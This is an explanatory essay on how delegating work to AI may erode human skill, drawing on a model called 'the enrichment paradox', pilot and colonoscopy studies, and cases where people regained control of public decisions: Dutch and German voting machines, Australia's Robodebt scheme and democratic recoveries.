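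A study of older software gives some idea of the effects of long-term use. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, now at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, published research on accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. He told Scientific American that when they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### A model in which lost skill stays lost

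With no measurements of recovery, the strongest claims about it come from theory. *The enrichment paradox* describes skill and delegation with two equations. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. In each unit of time,

change in skill = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do, 1 − D, and they learn faster the more they already know. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The paper's standard settings are α = 0.05 for learning and β = 0.03 for forgetting.

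If a team with a skill of 0.80 hands everything over to AI (D = 1), it learns nothing and forgets 3% of its remaining skill per unit of time, so its skill falls to 0.10 after 69 units. If the team then gives up AI entirely (D = 0), forgetting stops, but at first it regains only 0.005 per unit because it has so little skill to build on.

| Skill when AI is removed | Regained in the first unit of time | Time to reach 0.50 |
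|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0098 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 0.0050 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 78 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 92 |

Relearning speeds up as skill returns. The team's skill takes 69 units to climb from 0.10 back to 0.80, exactly as long as it took to fall. The paper says the climb from 0 to 0.50 takes about 2,000 units and warns of centuries of practice, but its equation gives 92 units.

The trap in the model comes mainly from the equation for delegation:

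change in delegation = [γ × (K − H) + δ × D] × D × (1 − D)

In the model, people delegate more when the AI's skill, K, is higher than their own and when others around them delegate. With γ and δ both at the standard 0.5 and K at 0.9, delegation keeps growing once it has passed 10%, even among people whose own skill is perfect. People in the model don't recover their skills because they never stop delegating.

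This also produces a threshold in the model, which the paper places at an AI skill of about 0.85. In simulations of 100 people, average human skill stays above 0.8 while AI skill is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when AI skill is 0.85 and to 0.16 when it is 0.90. The paper calls this an enrichment paradox because a better tool leaves its users less capable. The collapse would show hysteresis, meaning that making the AI worse again would not bring the skill back.

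The paper measures AI skill by exam and coding scores relative to human experts. On that measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so people crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The paper's model has no fixed timetable for a collapse, so the lack of an obvious one since then doesn't refute it. But a government can do little with a threshold that people can cross without noticing and without knowing when the consequences will follow.

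The model's data are about forgetting. For each of several studies, including the Polish one, the paper estimates a forgetting rate by fitting one number to one observed decline, which it acknowledges cannot test the model. The paper also compares the model with school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the model follows them closely. But scores fell for other reasons too, including school closures during Covid-19, and falling scores are little evidence of how people relearn. The learning rate fitted to these scores is 0.013, which would make every recovery in the example nearly four times as long.

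The paper accepts that the evidence supports its rates of decay but not yet its threshold. It cites Bastani's students as some support for its account of recovery, writing that those with the hint-giving chatbot "recovered fully". But those students had not fallen behind, so their results don't show recovery.

The model also treats a lapsed expert like a beginner with the same score. Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. The model is therefore probably too pessimistic about people who were once skilled, though it may be about right for people who never learned.

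### What airline pilots keep

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so their experience is the nearest thing to a long-term record. Some steer by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of each flight. *The enrichment paradox* cites simulator studies in which 38 to 44% of these pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, the ability to keep track of what the aircraft is doing and what comes next.

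Pilots' mental skills seem to fade more than their physical ones. According to the paper, Casner and Schooler found that pilots kept their hand-flying skills well but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over. The evidence on hand-flying is mixed, however. The paper also cites a study on this point by Haslbeck and Hoermann, titled *Flying the needles: flight deck automation erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots*. Pilots may still be able to control an aircraft but lose some precision.

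These figures don't show how much skill pilots have lost. The paper treats a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill that accumulated over 20 years. Suppose pilots' scores are spread evenly between 70 and 80, the pass mark is 70, and everyone loses four points. Then 40% of them fail, although the average score has fallen by only about 5%. A failure rate matters for safety, but it can greatly exaggerate how much skill people have to regain.

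The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, has issued two alerts recommending that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. The regulator evidently expects practice to preserve the skill, but its advice does not measure how much skill pilots regain through practice after losing some.

### Working without AI on purpose

In the model, regular practice without AI reduces the loss of skill but doesn't prevent it. When the AI's skill is 0.9 and no practice is required, people whose skill starts at about 0.8 end up at 0.16. If they must do a fifth of their tasks alone, they end up at 0.31. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but they still lose more than 60% of what they started with. Even when they do two-fifths of their tasks alone, they keep only about two-thirds of their original skill.

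The clinics provide a rough test of whether practice without AI preserves skill. After AI was installed, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than most proposals would require, yet their detection rate fell. The Japanese doctors also divided their work between rooms with and without AI, but their detection rate didn't fall. Either the Polish decline had other causes, or the amount of practice matters less than how people practice. Doctors usually don't find out when they overlook an adenoma, so working without AI may teach them little unless someone checks the results.

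Practising without AI may also harm patients. If AI raises detection by four percentage points, as it did in the veterans' hospitals, about 40 of every 1,000 patients examined without it go home with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Pilots can avoid this problem by practising in simulators. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations in which the adenomas are known, and students can do exercises whose results nobody depends on.

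Another approach is to change how people use AI, so that they keep practising while it helps them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing", which can mean making doctors commit to a judgement before they see the software's. The hint-giving chatbot in Turkey worked similarly, but it prevented a loss of skill, and nobody has shown that it would reverse one. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

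Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough while an instant answer is always available. A person who asks only for hints has to resist the temptation to get the full answer every day, and so does a firm whose competitors work faster. Rules that apply to everyone, like the licence checks for airline pilots, would remove some of the competitive pressure.

### From one person's skill to a society's

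A society can lose a skill without any individual getting worse at it. Suppose a country has 1,000 doctors who can do colonoscopies without AI, spread evenly across 40-year careers, and from now on every trainee learns only to work with AI. As the older doctors retire, the number who can work without AI falls to 500 after 20 years and to zero after 40. Researchers who tested each doctor every year would never see any one doctor's skill decline.

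The Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned their skills long before the software arrived. People who start with it may be at greater risk. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that students who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well. In a 2026 preprint described by FutureEd, Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on mathematical word problems in supervised exams but no worse on graphing problems, which are harder to do with a chatbot. The researchers could not prove that AI was the cause.

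Recovery then depends on whether any teachers are left. If 10 of the country's doctors could still work without AI, and everyone with the skill trained one colleague a year, there would be more than 1,000 of them again after seven years. If none could, trainees would have to learn from textbooks and recordings, with nobody to correct them. *The enrichment paradox* uses ε for the capacity to learn from almost nothing. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 time units to 28, so the paper recommends protecting apprenticeships, training programmes and written records. Keeping up the skills of a few dozen teachers would cost far less than requiring every doctor to work without AI one day a week.

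Skill is still a poor measure of influence. Most patients have never been able to perform a colonoscopy, yet they can change doctors, sue a hospital or vote out a health minister. But they rely on someone being able to tell when the software is wrong. If only the company that sells the software can tell, a regulator can legally overrule the company but has no independent grounds for doing so.

People can also keep a skill but lose the influence it gave them. English hand-loom weavers still knew how to weave after power looms made their work nearly worthless. More practice would not have restored their bargaining power, because the mill owners no longer needed their skill.

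## Cases in which people regained control of public decisions

People have sometimes regained control that they had given up or lost, although the hand-loom weavers never got their bargaining power back. The Netherlands and Germany withdrew their voting computers, and Australia abandoned an automated scheme for collecting welfare debts. Many countries have also returned to democracy after losing it.

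### Voting computers in the Netherlands

By March 2006, 97.7% of Dutch municipalities used voting machines, according to the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007), an official review. Voters pressed a button for their candidate, and the machine stored the votes and added them up when the polls closed. It kept no paper record, so in a recount officials could only print the same result again.

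Officials had also given up much of their ability to check the voting machines. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how one institute tested the machines, saw their program and kept its reports private. The government's long list of technical requirements did not mention recounts. *Netherlands* (2013), a case study by the National Democratic Institute, an American organization that supports democracy abroad, concludes that the responsible ministry lacked technical expertise and that suppliers had too much control. When Ireland judged the same make of machine unfit for its elections, the Dutch government at first said that everything was in order.

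In the summer of 2006, Rop Gonggrijp, who had founded the country's first internet provider, and a few other experts started a campaign called "We don't trust voting computers". They got some of the machines, took them apart and figured out how the program worked. On national television that October, seven weeks before a general election, they showed that anyone who swapped the program chips could make a machine give one party's votes to another. They also programmed one to play chess, to prove that it was an ordinary computer.

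They also discovered that the screens gave off radio signals, which could reveal to someone nearby how a person was voting. This had a faster legal effect because the law allowed officials to approve a machine only if it kept the ballot secret, while the rules barely covered checking the count. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended one make of machine, which about 10% of voters would have used. Some districts borrowed machines of another make, and others went back to paper.

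The advisory commission, which included Jacobs, preferred paper ballots because everyone can understand and check them. But counting them by hand is slow and prone to error, so the commission recommended machines that would print a ballot for the voter to inspect, and scanners to count the ballots. Engineers built a prototype shielded against eavesdropping. It weighed almost 100 kilograms, and officials would have had to test thousands of such machines one by one.

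Meanwhile, the campaigners had gone to court. On 1 October 2007 a district court withdrew approval from all the remaining machines, and the manufacturer's appeals failed, as NDI recounts. In May 2008, less than two years after the campaign began, the government decided that people would vote on paper. It still wanted poll workers to count with machines, but parliament refused.

Nobody can recount the votes cast on the machines in earlier elections. Some blind voters also lost a way to vote without help, because the return to paper ended the use of audio machines in eleven municipalities. Five years later, the ministry was still testing new ballot designs that would help them.

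The Dutch return to paper ballots has lasted. In October 2025 voters marked their ballots with red pencils, as Newsday (2025) reported. The largest party finished 29,668 votes ahead of the next, a lead of under 0.3% of valid votes, and the runner-up's leader shared unverified claims of irregularities. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the chairman of the Electoral Council replied that people had counted the votes by hand and made a few arithmetical mistakes, but that the result was reliable. Officials can settle such a dispute by recounting the paper ballots.

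Dutch elections still use computers, however. Since August 2025, municipalities have had to process the results with the Electoral Council's software, according to ODIHR's *The Netherlands, Early Parliamentary Elections, 29 October 2025* (2026), a report by European election observers. Computers do some of the adding up, but people have taken back the part of the work that lets them check the rest.

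### The German rule on checking an election

About two million Germans voted on machines from the same Dutch manufacturer in the 2005 federal election. Afterwards, the interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing company secrets. Two citizens challenged the election, and when parliament dismissed their objections in December 2006, they took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court.

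In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the judges ruled that the use of these electronic voting machines had been unconstitutional. They held that when voting is electronic, citizens without expert knowledge must be able to reliably check the essential steps of an election, which are casting the votes and working out the result. They derived this rule from the principle that elections are public, which they based on the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law.

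The rule is easiest to understand by applying it to different machines:

- A machine confirms each vote on its screen and prints the totals in the evening. It fails, because voters can't tell whether the vote it stored is the one they cast.
- The manufacturer publishes the program, and a government laboratory tests a sample machine. It still fails, because only specialists can judge the program and the tests.
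- The machine also prints each vote on paper, and the voter checks the slip before it goes into a ballot box. This machine can pass, because anyone can count the slips.

Citizens therefore don't need to understand how a machine works, as long as they can check its result without relying on it. Whether they can check it can depend more on whether the machine leaves a simple record than on how complicated the machine is.

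The judges accepted that machines prevent some counting errors and spoiled ballots, but did not think this justified an election that people cannot check. They were more worried about the scale of a possible fraud. A dishonest official at a polling station that takes 1,000 votes can falsify at most 1,000 paper ballots, and has to do it in front of colleagues. Someone who altered the program before it was copied to every machine could have changed two million votes without entering a polling station. The judges also pointed out that the constitution doesn't require a quick result, and that German officials usually had a provisional one within hours anyway.

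There is a good reason for a strict rule about elections, even though people trust experts with aircraft and medicines. A government that licenses a dangerous medicine can lose the next election. But if voters have to rely on the government's own experts to know whether that election was honest, they have no independent way to remove a government that cheats. This is a weaker reason to apply the same rule to every public use of software, because citizens who can check an election can still remove officials who supervise the other uses badly.

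The judgment came about three and a half years after the election. The judges did not order a new vote because they had no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009). The elected parliament stayed in place, and the two million votes cast on the machines remain impossible to verify. The judges did not ban voting machines altogether, but Germany has not used any in a federal election since 2005, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* (2022).

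### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australians who receive welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office, however, had figures for the whole year. In 2015 the government began to compare the two automatically, to find people who had reported too little. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

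1. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that the reported figure was right.
4. If the person failed to do so, the agency demanded part of the benefit back.

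Suppose a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit during that time. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 dollars a fortnight. She earns 26,000 dollars over the year, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

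| For each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of 5,200 dollars for someone who owes nothing. The same calculation would have been right for someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that it suited people with stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. Students did especially badly, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

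Officials had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt it became automatic whenever people did not provide other evidence that the agency accepted. In a passage reprinted by the campaign group Self-Employed Australia, the inquiry found that the planned savings depended on this, and that the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" within the agency. The government had therefore automated the judgement about whether an average was fair to a particular person. It also left people to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, since the scheme covered tax years back to 2010–11.

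### How Robodebt ended

Before the scheme began, government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with welfare law. But the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal doubts about it. The anti-corruption commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were helping to prepare the proposal.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether the debts were accurate and legal. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints about government, investigated. Another official intentionally misled him, according to the commission. In April he concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed.

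Robodebt ran for another two and a half years. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases during that time, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued for everyone else. In September 2019 the government's senior legal adviser told it that parts of the method broke the law. That November the Federal Court ruled a debt unlawful, and the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had collected.

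The scheme had lasted four and a half years and raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). That averages about 2,000 dollars each, and most of these people had little to spare.

A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, opened in 2022, nearly three years after the court case. The scheme had already ended, but the commission established who had known what. An earlier settlement had not taken account of the evidence it uncovered, so in June 2026 a judge approved a further 475 million dollars for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now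 cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, well above the debts it was meant to collect.

Some people went hungry because of the debts and some died by suicide, and refunds could not repair that harm. No one has gone to prison for misleading ministers or the Ombudsman. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them for prosecution because their key admissions cannot be used in a criminal trial.

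Robodebt resembles a temperature overshoot because stopping it prevented further harm but didn't undo the harm already done, and how long it lasted mattered a great deal. If the Ombudsman had received truthful answers in 2017, he might have stopped it more than two years sooner. An overseer with every formal power to investigate can still fail if only the people defending a system understand it.

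### Recoveries of democracy

Voters have also regained control over whole governments. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, measures how democratic countries are. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used its data to identify episodes between 1900 and 2022 in which a country became less democratic and then, soon afterwards and as part of the same course of events, more democratic again. They called these episodes democratic turnarounds, and V-Dem now calls them U-turns.

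In a later policy brief covering 1900 to 2023, V-Dem reports that 46% of the declines that began in democracies ended in a U-turn after democracy broke down. Zambia and the Maldives are recent examples. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary published by the European Union, reports that another 11% stopped before democracy broke down. The remaining 43% had neither kind of recovery, though some of those declines may still be under way.

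Losing democracy is therefore often reversible. Most countries that made a U-turn regained roughly their earlier level of democracy, usually within five years of the start of the decline. This quick recovery could mean that people have the best chance if they act before a new ruler has replaced the judges and taken over the broadcasters. It could also mean that weak rulers fall quickly whatever people do, and strong ones stay. The percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

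They also don't show much about which power forced each change. In Zambia, voters forced it by replacing the president in the 2021 election. Where democratic decline stopped before a breakdown, the would-be autocrat had typically made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy. People who want to recover their influence can exploit such a mistake but can't count on one.

Some political scientists think these recoveries are worth much less than they appear. They found that nearly 90% of the countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994 failed to sustain their restored level of democracy for five years. One reason is that even a short period of autocracy can leave behind repressive laws that are hard to repeal. This is a form of hysteresis, since a country may not return to its earlier condition even after replacing its ruler.

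The two findings are compatible, because V-Dem's figures describe how often countries recover and its critics examine how long those recoveries last. The findings cover different periods and may define recovery differently, so it would be wrong to multiply them and conclude that only 5% of declines end in a lasting recovery. A country can also fail to sustain its level of democracy without becoming an autocracy again. Still, the criticism is a strong reason not to assume that a U-turn will last. The Dutch return to paper voting has been far more stable, probably because it needed one decision about one procedure, whereas a restored democracy depends on many institutions.

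### What made a return possible

Courts were decisive in all three countries that gave up a machine, because they could overrule the ministry that had chosen it. The Ombudsman and the Australian tribunals show that a weaker or narrower power may not be enough. Judges also needed a rule to apply. The Dutch minister acted first on ballot secrecy because the law protected it, although the campaigners cared at least as much about checking the count. A government that wants people to be able to take a decision back from AI would do well to put the right to check that decision into law beforehand.

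People outside the ministries also needed their own evidence. Gonggrijp's group could buy and dismantle the machines, and NDI credits much of the group's success to freedom of information law. Australians could sometimes produce old payslips, and the government later used its records of each debt to work out whom to repay. If the agency had kept only the final balances, a court could still have ended the scheme, but refunds would have been much harder to calculate. The German voting machines left no such records, so the complainants could not find out whether the count had been right, even after they won their case.

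The older methods also still worked. In 2006, some Dutch districts had three weeks to replace their voting machines and switched to paper in time, partly because places such as Amsterdam had voted by pencil until that year. Most Germans had never stopped using paper. Counting ballots takes patience but little training, so the skill was easy to recover, unlike a doctor's ability to find growths without software. Australian law already described the alternative to averaging income, which was to establish what a person had earned each fortnight. That took more staff time, but officials had done it before.

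Restored democracies also rely on what survives from the earlier one. Voters know how to hold an election, former judges and civil servants may be available to return, and parties may have survived in exile or in opposition. People retire and records disappear over time, which may be another reason why the quickest recoveries are the most common.

### Why these returns were affordable

Neither system was better than the people it had replaced at the most important part of the job. The voting computers were faster, but nobody could check them, and Robodebt was cheaper to run but often wrong. Giving them up therefore meant losing little except faster counts and savings that the government should never have expected.

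The Dutch and Australian governments also had no competitors in counting votes or paying benefits, so neither lost business by returning to a slower method, as a private firm might. Suppose AI settles an insurance claim for 2 dollars and a person does it for 40. An insurer with a million claims a year that went back to people would spend 38 million dollars more than its rivals, and customers might leave before anyone could judge whether the decisions had improved. A law that applied to every insurer would remove that disadvantage within a country, but not against insurers abroad.

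If the machine is better than people at the work itself, as bowel-screening software may be, giving the work back to people also harms those it serves, so a judge would have good reason to hesitate before ordering it. A less harmful option, based on the German rule, is to keep the machine but require a record that people can check without it. This is simple for a vote but much harder for a medical or military judgement, where checking the answer may take as much skill as producing it.

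The democratic recoveries were difficult, and rulers fought to prevent many of them. But those rulers still needed their people, as states did when workers won the vote, so these recoveries provide little evidence about the case that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which people have lost both control and the means to regain it.
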